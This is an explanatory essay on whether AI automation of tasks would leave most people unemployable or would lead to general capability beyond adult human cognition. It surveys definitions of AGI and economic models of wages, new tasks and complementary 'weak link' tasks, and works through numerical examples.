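# Does automating tasks with AI lead to general capability beyond adult human cognition?

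## What is being claimed, and what the words mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform a growing number of tasks that employers pay people to do. For example, a law firm might use an AI system to draft a contract clause, translate it into Portuguese and write the code that files the finished document. The system might do this well enough that the partners stop giving the work to their junior lawyer. Some people infer from cases like this that AI will make most of the population unemployable. Others infer that AI will acquire a general cognitive capability beyond that of any adult human. Critics answer that both groups mistake success at many tasks for general capability (the conflation objection).

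The case alone leaves both questions open. The junior lawyer may lose her job, or she may spend the hours she saves with clients. The system may learn tax law from a handful of examples, or it may fail on the first contract unlike anything in its training data.

### Tasks, jobs and general capability

A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract clause. A job is a bundle of tasks, with one person responsible for the combined result. A junior lawyer drafts clauses, but she also notices when a client has asked for the wrong contract and has to explain herself when a clause fails in court.

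Task automation means that a machine performs a task to the required standard, at lower cost, and without a person doing it. This is stricter than everyday usage. For example, a machine might draft contracts for a lawyer. If she has to rewrite every third clause, its drafts don't meet the standard. If checking them takes her as long as writing them would have, the firm saves nothing. If she steers the machine sentence by sentence, she is still doing the drafting herself, though with a better tool.

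Forecasters seem to treat tasks and jobs very differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The same surveys give a median date of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 69 years later. If a job were only a list of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, so the surveys are poor evidence for the 2116 date. They are still fair evidence that people who know the field regard the two events as distinct.

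General capability is the ability to perform, or quickly learn, cognitive tasks across many domains, including tasks that nobody prepared the system for. The last condition matters most, because engineers could give a machine a thousand separate skills and it could still fail at the next task. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches humans in general, is ambiguous on this point. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, and distinguishes the ability to perform many predefined tasks from the capability to be trained for any task. The law firm's system performs several predefined tasks, but the firm has not yet had occasion to find out how readily it would learn others.

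### The two theses and their four combinations

The unemployability thesis is the claim that AI will leave most people unable to get work that pays a living wage. It concerns pay and implies nothing about minds. A man who can find only occasional work, for less than he needs to live on, is evidence for the thesis even though official statistics may list him as employed, while a woman who lives well on what she earns in two days a week is evidence against it.

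The beyond-human thesis is the claim that task automation will lead to general capability beyond the cognition of any adult human. For the thesis to be true, capability must reach that level, and task automation must be what leads to it. If researchers built a superhuman mind by copying the brain in fine detail, with no help from the automation of paid work, they would reach that level, but the thesis would still be wrong about the route.

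Either thesis can hold without the other. The law firm's future can go four ways.

Both could come true. Successors to the firm's system could learn any profession within days and direct robots that build houses and nurse the sick, all at a lower hourly cost than a person needs to live on.

The unemployability thesis could be true on its own. Thousands of machines, each built for a single task, could together do nearly everything that employers pay for. The machine that drafts contracts could not read an X-ray, and no machine in the collection could learn an occupation that its engineers did not foresee. Most people would have no paid work, yet no mind would be more capable than an adult human's. This scenario has a weakness, because new kinds of work keep appearing and people could do that work until somebody built a machine for it. Engineers would have to build each new machine very quickly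 to keep most people out of work.

Suppose instead that a single system reasons better than any living scientist but costs several thousand dollars an hour to run. Its owners use it only for drug design and physics, while schools, kitchens and building sites keep hiring people. The beyond-human thesis may then be true and the unemployability thesis false, because the high price keeps people in work. If the price collapsed, something else would have to keep them in work, such as customers who insist on a human being.

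Alternatively, the system never becomes capable of much beyond documents, contracts become cheap enough for small businesses to order them, and the firm hires a second junior lawyer to serve the new clients. Both theses are then false, although the system has automated drafting completely.

Anyone who argues from one thesis to the other therefore needs an extra premise. Inferring mass unemployability from a superhuman mind requires a premise about costs and about what people will still want from other people. The reverse inference requires the premise that only a generally capable system could do so many jobs.

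### Keynes, Simon and Nilsson

Both ideas are much older than current AI systems. The economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment that results when people find ways to economise on labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected the new uses to catch up, and called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high. People would share out the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week, and their hard problem would be what to do with the leisure. Keynes was therefore predicting that people would work less, whereas the unemployability thesis holds that most people will be unable to sell their labour at all. To reach that thesis from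 his definition, one has to add that the new uses never catch up, or that machines take over each new use as soon as somebody thinks of it.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was gloomier in the years after the Second World War. *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (The American Interest, 2020) recounts that he called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour and held that workers who compete with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. His argument explains why the thesis refers to a living wage. A person can nearly always find work at a low enough wage, but that wage may be too low to live on.

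Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, made claims about both minds and work. In a 1957 talk quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he said there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He also predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". *Herbert A. Simon*, on the AI prediction website AGIRecord, traces that sentence to his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while The American Interest dates it to 1956. No such machine existed twenty years after either date.

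Simon did not conclude that people would have nothing to do. He expected average family income in the United States to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century, and had no doubt that families would find uses for all of it. The economist Robert Heilbroner scoffed at this in a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). He carried Simon's growth rate of three per cent a year forward to $224,000 a century later and found it hard to believe that demand would not hit a ceiling well before that. They disagreed about human wants, so knowing what machines can do would not settle which of them was right.

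Nils Nilsson, another early leader of the field, connected work and mind more tightly than Simon had. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he asked whether machines capable of reasoning, judgement and perception would cause unemployment, and set out two opposing views, one of which held that AI differs little from earlier technologies of automation. In 2005 he suggested an "employment test" to replace Alan Turing's test of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. The new test, described in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints, would measure progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. The sample of jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides runs from financial examiner and computer programmer to housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a machine that can only handle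 text would score low.

The employment test counts whole jobs, so automating some of a job's tasks isn't enough to pass it. But it only requires a machine to do each job "acceptably", which sets no limit on cost. A machine could pass for every job on the list and still put nobody out of work, because it cost ten times as much as the people who now do those jobs.

### AGI as work performed, and AGI as abilities possessed

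Nilsson's test is one of several economic definitions of AGI, which are based on the work that machines perform. The best-known is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Outperforming humans is a stricter requirement than "acceptably perform", though the definition covers only most work rather than all of it. It does not specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or the number of different tasks. AGI is still central to OpenAI's mission. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeats that the company wants AGI to benefit all of humanity, but does not define the term.

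Any measure of this kind is hard to apply over time because the body of valuable work changes. Farm machinery now outperforms people at most of the field work they did in 1800, but people have moved into other occupations, so anyone measuring the share of work that machines can do has to start again with a new list. Another objection, which Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make in *Unsocial Intelligence*, is that an economic definition assumes that unpaid or badly paid work matters less, which is a value judgement.

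Cognitive definitions of AGI are based on abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. They select ten broad abilities from it, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing, and measure them with tests adapted from those designed for people. Each ability counts for ten per cent of the total score, and a score of 100 per cent signifies AGI. The test excludes physical skills and specialised skills with a market price, and they say explicitly that the score does not directly predict automation. They reject commercial success as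 a measure of AGI because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

The same paper distinguishes AGI from several other kinds of AI that might arrive before or after it. Three of them are relevant to the two theses.

| Term | What the system can do | Bearing on the theses |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Establishes neither thesis |
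| Replacement AI | Perform almost all tasks, physical ones included, more effectively and affordably than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete | Would bear out the unemployability thesis |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | Would bear out the beyond-human thesis, if task automation was the route |
| Recursive AI | Conduct all of AI research and development independently and create markedly more advanced AI without human input | A possible route to superintelligence |

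Recursive AI is the most important link for people who hold the beyond-human thesis, because it would complete the feedback loop that the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. It is also a kind of task automation, since it automates the tasks of AI researchers.

The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues and under one that equates intelligence with efficiency in acquiring new skills. The economic definition gave no verdict, for lack of evidence that the systems had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, using sources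 from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may not hold for newer systems, though the definitions would still differ.

### Which human?

"Human-level" and "beyond human" also depend on which human is used for comparison, and people differ widely in ability. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI which cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number. When the customer complains, the company replies that most people cannot do these things either. The AI therefore counts as human-level when compared with a typical adult.

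Hendrycks and colleagues set their bar higher than that. A score of 100 per cent represents a highly proficient individual who has mastered all the tested areas, which is more than a college degree certifies. This is still below what they call a superhuman aggregate, the combined knowledge and skills of all well-educated people. Matching the best expert in each field is a different and much higher bar, because no single person is the best translator, surgeon and number theorist.

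Suppose three people work in three different fields, and each scores 90 in her own field and 20 in the other two, for an average of about 43. A machine that scores 60 in every field has a higher average than any of them but loses to the specialist in each field. Whether it is "beyond any adult" depends on whether one compares averages or goes field by field, and people arguing about superintelligence often don't specify which they mean. Yampolskiy compares averages when he suggests that a single agent combining the narrow AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any person across all possible problem domains. Winning on that average would mean little, because the set of all possible problems includes endless arithmetic that nobody cares about.

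Employers compare a machine with the people who apply for the job, who usually have training, so the typical adult is the wrong comparison for the unemployability thesis. A machine that is only as good at dentistry as the typical adult would not take work from dentists. But a machine could take work from ordinary dentists without being better than the best one, provided that it is cheap.

The most demanding standard is surpassing humanity as a whole, and Yampolskiy concedes that his combined agent might not meet it. Groups can do things that none of their members can do alone. Physics is the work of many thousands of people who divide up the problems and correct one another's mistakes, so a system could surpass every individual physicist without surpassing all of them working together.

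## The case that automation will leave most people unemployable

AI would need less capability to make most people unemployable than to surpass adult human cognition, because a cheap machine can take work from ordinary workers without outperforming the best of them. Some of the people who take the prospect of mass unemployability most seriously think that machines without general intelligence could cause much of it.

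### Task encroachment

The economist Daniel Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, argued that a hypothesis from 2003 had often led economists to underestimate machines. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had proposed that machines could take over "routine" tasks, whose rules a person can write down, but would struggle with tasks that depend on judgement or intuition. This was comforting, because displaced workers could move to the tasks that nobody knew how to write rules for. But software has learned to recognise some diseases from thousands of labelled images, for example, even though doctors cannot fully explain how they recognise them.

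Susskind calls the underlying error the "artificial intelligence fallacy", which HR Magazine's *Asking if AI is smarter than us is the wrong approach* describes as the assumption that a machine can match a person at a task only by working as the person does. His example is Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov could have explained a few opening moves, but would eventually have had to appeal to gut feeling and creativity. Deep Blue had neither, but by Susskind's account it calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could hold at most 110 in his head. UNLEASH (2025) quotes him as saying that machines "might never think like us, or reason like us, or feel like us".

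If he is right, the thesis may not require AGI under a cognitive definition. A law firm could use a system that drafts contracts even if it did nothing else, just as Deep Blue could play chess but not draft a contract. UnHerd concludes from Susskind's work that narrow systems are already taking over tasks that economists had classed as non-routine, so nothing fundamental limits this process, which Susskind calls task encroachment. In a lecture at Gresham College, Susskind (2026) proposed that economists stop trying to draw boundaries around AI and assume that it will "gradually, but relentlessly" take on more tasks.

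The history doesn't fully justify the word "relentlessly." Economists misjudged the limits of automation, which is a good reason to distrust the next limits they propose, but it doesn't show that there are none. Susskind himself expects some work to remain for people.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further in *Homo Deus* (2016), where he describes a future "useless class" of people who are unemployable, not just unemployed. In *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), he argues that people have physical and cognitive abilities, and that they moved into cognitive work when machines took over much of the physical work. If machines outperform people at cognitive work too, Harari knows of no third kind of ability they could use instead. This is a good argument against assuming that the future will resemble the past, but it doesn't show how much cognitive work machines will take over, or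 at what price.

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford argues that new industries will rarely need much labour, because their founders will build them around information technology from the start. He therefore rejects the usual reassurance that new industries will hire the people who lose their jobs in old ones. He also worries that workers without wages will stop buying what businesses sell.

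### Old tasks, new tasks

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the model that economists most often use to analyse these claims. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises its main effects. In the model, a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. When machines become cheaper for a task, people lose it (the displacement effect). The firm's costs fall, so it can sell more and needs more of the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect). New tasks also appear, such as checking the machines' output, and people move to them (the reinstatement effect).

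A small example shows how losses and gains can balance. Suppose people do 100 tasks. Each year machines take over 10 per cent of the tasks people still do, and people take up 6 new ones. People do 96 tasks after one year, 92.4 after two and about 74 after ten. The number settles at 60, where the 10 per cent lost each year equals the 6 gained. If machines took 20 per cent a year, it would settle at 30. Faster automation lowers this number but cannot bring it to zero while people still get the new tasks first.

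Now suppose that machines take a share q of the new tasks on arrival. People then gain only 6(1 − q) tasks a year, and the number they hold settles at 60(1 − q). That is 30 tasks if machines take half of the new ones and 6 if they take nine-tenths. The number falls toward zero only if machines take every new task (q = 1), in which case people would have about 12 of their original 100 tasks after twenty years and less than one after forty-four.

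People would therefore become fully unemployable only if machines could do new tasks as soon as they appear, or if new tasks stopped appearing. Machines would need general capability to do new tasks immediately, because engineers can build narrow machines for existing tasks but not for a task nobody has thought of. Susskind's argument about Deep Blue is therefore much stronger for old tasks than for new ones, since the rules of chess had been fixed for centuries. Ford's prediction about new industries amounts to predicting that q will be high.

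Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, replies that new tasks are less new than they look. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, take the example of prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what result she wants, writes an instruction, reads the answer, judges it and tries again. People did all of this long before generative AI existed. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue more generally that people have a "finite set of cognitive and physical capabilities", so machines that replicate all of them can also do any task that people might invent.

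That seems right about machines that have the whole set. But a machine for writing and another for judging can't do a prompt engineer's work until something combines them for that new purpose. If a person has to combine them, she has a job, and a machine that could do it for any purpose would have much of what "general capability" means. The reply makes it more plausible that q could reach 1, but it doesn't show that narrow machines could raise it that far.

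People could lose their livelihoods well before q reaches 1. At an automation rate of 10 per cent a year, people do a new task for ten years on average before machines take it over. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks each year, that average would fall to two years, and a three-year training course would prepare most students for work that no longer existed. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds that generative AI automates cognitive tasks, the kind of work in which new human tasks have most often appeared, and that schools, regulators and firms adapt more slowly than the technology improves. Trammell and Korinek, however, warn against extrapolating from lists of today's tasks, because these lists leave out the new and often more complex tasks that keep appearing. Full automation may therefore be further off than such extrapolation implies.

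The number of tasks also doesn't determine the number of jobs. Sixty tasks might occupy the whole workforce if customers want enough of what they produce, or only a small part of it. Jobs also bundle tasks, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) calls a job fully automated only when machines can do all its core tasks. If machines can do 90 per cent of all tasks, and a job has ten core tasks drawn independently from the whole range, the chance that machines can do the whole job is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. At 99 per cent of tasks, it is about 90 per cent. On this calculation, most jobs survive until automation is nearly complete and then disappear quickly. Real jobs bundle similar tasks, though, so some would disappear much earlier than the formula implies and others later.

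### When wages rise and when they collapse

Korinek and Suh ask what the remaining tasks would pay. They divide work into "atomistic" tasks, much smaller than the entries in a job description. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground is easy for people but takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers. An automation index marks the most complex task machines can do at a given time, and they assume it grows exponentially, as computing power has.

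Much then depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. If there is, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, the index passes the hardest human task on a definite date. Machines can then do all human work, which is Korinek and Suh's economic definition of AGI. If there is no limit, some tasks always remain beyond the index, though they may become a very small fraction of human work.

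Korinek and Suh treat the tasks as complementary, meaning that all of them are needed and a surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. In their model, automation raises wages at first. Machines take over some tasks and people concentrate on the rest, and employers pay those people well because output depends on them. Eventually there are more than enough people to do the few tasks that machines can't. The surplus workers have to compete with machines for the other tasks, which pulls everyone's wage down to what a unit of machinery earns.

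The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on the ratio of capital to labour. If the two are equal, measured in units that are equally productive at a task machines can do, that point comes when machines can do half of all tasks. If there is ten times as much capital as labour, it comes at ten-elevenths. Korinek and Suh calculate wages for the second case, assuming strongly complementary tasks. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, but once machines can do about 83 per cent, wages fall by roughly 85 per cent. High wages late in the process would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high.

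Automation also encourages investment, and more machinery makes workers scarce again relative to capital. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. They simulate four versions, all starting from an economy in which machines do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of income.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages and output |
|---|---|---|
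| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Both grow indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete; output eventually grows 18% a year |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years; growth takes off sooner |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, with a long tail of harder ones | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 as capital catches up |

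When human work has no upper limit of complexity, the effect on wages depends on the pace of automation. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their formulas imply that wages keep growing in the long run as long as machines take over less than about 18 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the case of the 100 tasks, if no new tasks appeared and machines took over 10 per cent of the remainder every year, the human share would shrink towards zero, but wages would still grow by about 15 per cent a year, while output grew by 18 per cent. The few tasks left to people would be indispensable, and everyone would be working on them. No real economy has sustained growth like this, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show that the number of tasks left to people is a poor guide to their pay.

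The optimistic result assumes that every worker can do the hardest remaining tasks. Korinek and Suh drop that assumption in an extension where people differ in the most complex task they can manage. A shrinking group of the most capable workers may then earn ever more, while a growing majority earns no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work. This is the closest their work comes to Harari's useless class.

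People still earn a wage after a "collapse" in the simulations. It falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.40 units of output (calculated from the published values) to 0.50. A worker on $60,000 would end up with about $21,000. The model measures wages in goods, so this already allows for any fall in prices. The rest of the economy would keep growing by 18 per cent a year while the wage stayed the same.

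Korinek and Suh also extend their model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after twenty-five. If machines also automate research, productivity rises and raises wages, even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not model both effects together, so their results can't show which would be larger.

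### Growth without workers

Economies today need people to grow. A company that buys a second truck needs a second driver, and extra capital without extra labour soon yields little. Trammell and Korinek examine what happens when machines can replace labour throughout production, including the production of more machines. The company could then buy a self-driving truck from a fully automated factory.

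Suppose people produce 100 units of goods a year and machines produce another 100. The machines build more machines, so their output doubles every year. After ten years they produce 102,400 units, while people still produce 100. The labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) has fallen from half to about 0.1%. If engineers also keep improving the machines, growth speeds up. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next.

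Shortages of natural resources would slow this down, but perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 per cent. They calculate that if it stayed at 5 per cent, full automation would raise capital's share from 33 to 95 per cent and the economy's long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

Trammell and Korinek also argue that as long as machines that can do all human work can be built at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. If wages keep rising with general prosperity, such a machine will at some point be cheaper than a teacher, even if nobody has improved it. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and it depends on wages rising first, so a teacher replaced in this way would already have become very well paid.

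None of this was visible in the economic data when Trammell and Korinek revised their paper in September 2025. Capital and labour were still complements, and growth was not accelerating. They consider this weak evidence against a sudden change, because conventional statistics may give little warning if AI automates research first.

### Whether people could still earn a living

The labour share can vanish without workers becoming destitute. In the example with the self-building machines, people still produced 100 units after ten years and could still earn 100. Their share collapsed because everything else grew. To show that people cannot earn a living, one has to show that the wage itself falls too low.

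Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise, stagnate or fall. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, wages rise quickly along with output, because each extra machine makes human work slightly more valuable. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate. Wages can also fall, because owners may buy robots instead of tools for people. For example, a farmer may buy driverless machines instead of tractors for his workers, and workers without tractors produce less.

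Scarce natural resources make a fall in wages more likely. When all technical progress goes into better machines, wages rise only if machines are a poor enough substitute for people. If natural resources account for 5 per cent of income, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that wages fall when the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is above about 20. At that level, a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines would lead firms to use about 20 per cent more machinery per worker. Trammell and Korinek cite research that puts today's elasticity no higher than 1.

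Other recent models also distinguish the labour share from wages. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI reduces the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above 1, but it lowers wages only at elasticities outside the range of existing estimates. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Growth of only about 16 per cent in output per worker over those 32 years would have been enough to keep average pay from falling. The same paper estimates that further automation would raise average wages again. However, these estimates come from economies whose machines could not do most cognitive work. The unemployability thesis is about machines that would be much closer substitutes for people, so past elasticities may be a poor guide.

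Averages also hide losses among the workers AI replaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers by whether AI replaces or assists them. Once AI becomes productive enough to compete with the replaceable workers, its falling price lowers their wages in absolute terms, even as total output rises. The wages of workers it assists grow faster than output. Whether most people would lose depends on how many are replaceable, and machines that could do nearly everything would make that group very large.

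Most of these models can't produce mass unemployment because of how economists build them. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that the basic task models assume full employment, so people who lose their tasks move smoothly to other work, possibly at lower pay. Such a model counts a person whose labour is worth two dollars an hour as employed, though in reality she might refuse the work or a minimum-wage law might forbid it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply after full automation, but that unemployment will depend partly on whether people are willing to work for any wage. Comparative advantage may leave people with something to do even when machines are better at everything, but that work may not pay enough to live on.

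The loss of customers that Ford worries about could make matters worse. In Chen's model, firms replace workers, those workers spend less, and other firms respond to weak sales by replacing more of their own workers. The labour share holds steady or rises if new tasks appear fast enough. Otherwise it may settle at a lower level or, if AI improves faster than a certain threshold, spiral to zero. The danger is greater because the best-paid fifth of American earners, many of them in office jobs exposed to AI, account for an estimated 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. Chen presents this as a stress test, not a forecast. The spiral to zero is also hard to reconcile with Chen's estimate that firms would eventually hand only about half of all tasks to AI. In Trammell and Korinek's models, growth can continue despite weak consumer spending because the owners of machines can use the output to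 build more machines.

So growth in output does not by itself imply that people cannot earn a living. That follows only if machines can replace people almost perfectly, in new tasks as well as old ones, for less than a person needs to live on. People might still live well then if they owned some of the machines. But most people acquire property by saving from their wages, and *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* points out that they can no longer do this when total labour income collapses, even if a few human jobs survive and pay well. Anyone who owned nothing by then would have to live on what the owners or the state chose to give them.

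## The case that human work persists

Some economists doubt that machines will ever replace people completely or cheaply enough to leave most people unable to earn a living. Others accept that this may happen eventually, but expect employers to adopt the machines slowly enough for people to adjust.

### New work

Each edition of the US Census Bureau's occupational index lists about 30,000 job titles that people write on their census forms. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared successive editions to find when each title first appeared. They estimate that most employed Americans now work in specialties introduced after 1940.

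Brynjolfsson (2022) writes in *The Turing Trap* that 60 per cent of workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This makes the work sound newer than it is. Electricians, for example, were wiring houses long before anyone installed solar panels. As Autor and colleagues point out, many new job titles reflect new expertise within an old activity, or a niche that has grown large enough to support its own specialists. These specialties can still provide jobs, even when the underlying activity is old.

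Brynjolfsson uses a thought experiment to show why new work matters. Suppose that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend, had built machines that did everything the ancient Greeks did for a living, including herding sheep, weaving tunics and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and complete leisure, but they would still have been much poorer and less healthy than people are today. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, which people had to do new tasks to produce.

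Automation doesn't seem to create these new tasks. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents granted since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails, for example, gave nail technicians something new to sell. They counted a patent as automating an occupation if it resembled the tasks its workers perform, as a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine did. New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many augmenting patents and in those where demand was growing. Automating patents did not predict new titles, and they reduced employment. Their negative effect on employment seems to have grown since 1980, while the gains from augmentation have not, though Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to be sure. People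 have therefore kept finding new work because inventors also created new things for them to do, which may not keep pace with automation.

The best reply to the argument from new work is that machines may do the new work too. The census index can't rule this out, because it lists only jobs that people hold and so omits any new task that went straight to a machine. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure such tasks. The 60 per cent figure therefore can't be used to estimate q, the share of new tasks that machines take on arrival. That share was probably low in the past, when all machines were narrow. A machine with general capability could learn to work in a modern hospital, where Daedalus's bloodletting machine would have been useless.

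New work also tends to pay well. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that it creates new kinds of expertise, which earn a premium. A solar electrician, for example, can charge more while few others know how to do the work. That premium may not last, since the expertise would no longer be scarce if a machine learned it and its owner ran a million copies. Autor and colleagues also found that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work, so the people who lose old tasks often don't get the new ones.

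### Complementary tasks

Even without new tasks, people might keep working if production still needs some of the old ones. The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often lose share of the economy to industries whose productivity grows slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a household spends $50 a week on clothes and $50 on piano lessons, and machines then cut the price of clothes by 90 per cent. The household now buys twice as many clothes for $10 and still pays $50 for the lessons. The piano teacher teaches no better than before, but her share of this spending has risen from 50 to 83 per cent.

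*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies this idea to automation. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100 per cent. Workers still receive about two-thirds of all income in the long run, because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes on what people still do. As in Korinek and Suh's work, the outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to capital accumulation. Aghion and colleagues assumed a pace of automation that leads to this result, and they say that economists don't yet know enough to predict the real one.

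Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the essential tasks that are hard to improve "weak links". In a simple version of their model, an economy has n tasks, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each that people or machines complete. Total output is then

Y = [(Y₁^r + Y₂^r + … + Yₙ^r) / n]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complementary, and output stays finite even when machines do all but one of them infinitely fast.

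If σ is one half, r is −1 and output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' productivities, which is 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. With 20 tasks that each have a productivity of 1, output is 1. If machines make ten of the tasks instantaneous and workers do the other ten as before, the reciprocals of the instantaneous tasks fall to 0, the average reciprocal falls to one half, and output only doubles. If machines make 19 of the tasks instantaneous, the average reciprocal falls to one-twentieth and output rises to 20. Jones and Tonetti think tasks are even harder to substitute for one another and set σ at 0.3. At that value, making the same 19 tasks instantaneous raises output only to 3.6.

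These results assume that workers keep doing the same tasks. If everyone whose tasks became instantaneous could move to the remaining tasks, output would grow much more. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the productivity of workers who can move gives the following multiples.

| Tasks made instantaneous | Workers stay, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 | Workers stay, σ = 0.3 | Workers move, σ = 0.3 |
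|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Since the instantaneous tasks cost nothing, all the income would go to the people doing the rest. This would be extremely good for workers who can do those remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti list some that may not be automated for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. An accountant who can do none of these could become unemployable while electricians earn very high incomes.

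There is some evidence that weak links matter. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 per cent, as one would expect if computing complements other things and extra computing is worth less and less without them. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Over the same period, workers' share of income fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. The task figures are shaky because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic".

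On these assumptions, even enormous progress in a single field raises output only slightly. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. If machines did all of that work infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. If they did the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of output, the gain would be 18 per cent with σ at 0.3. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, which computers do almost instantly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

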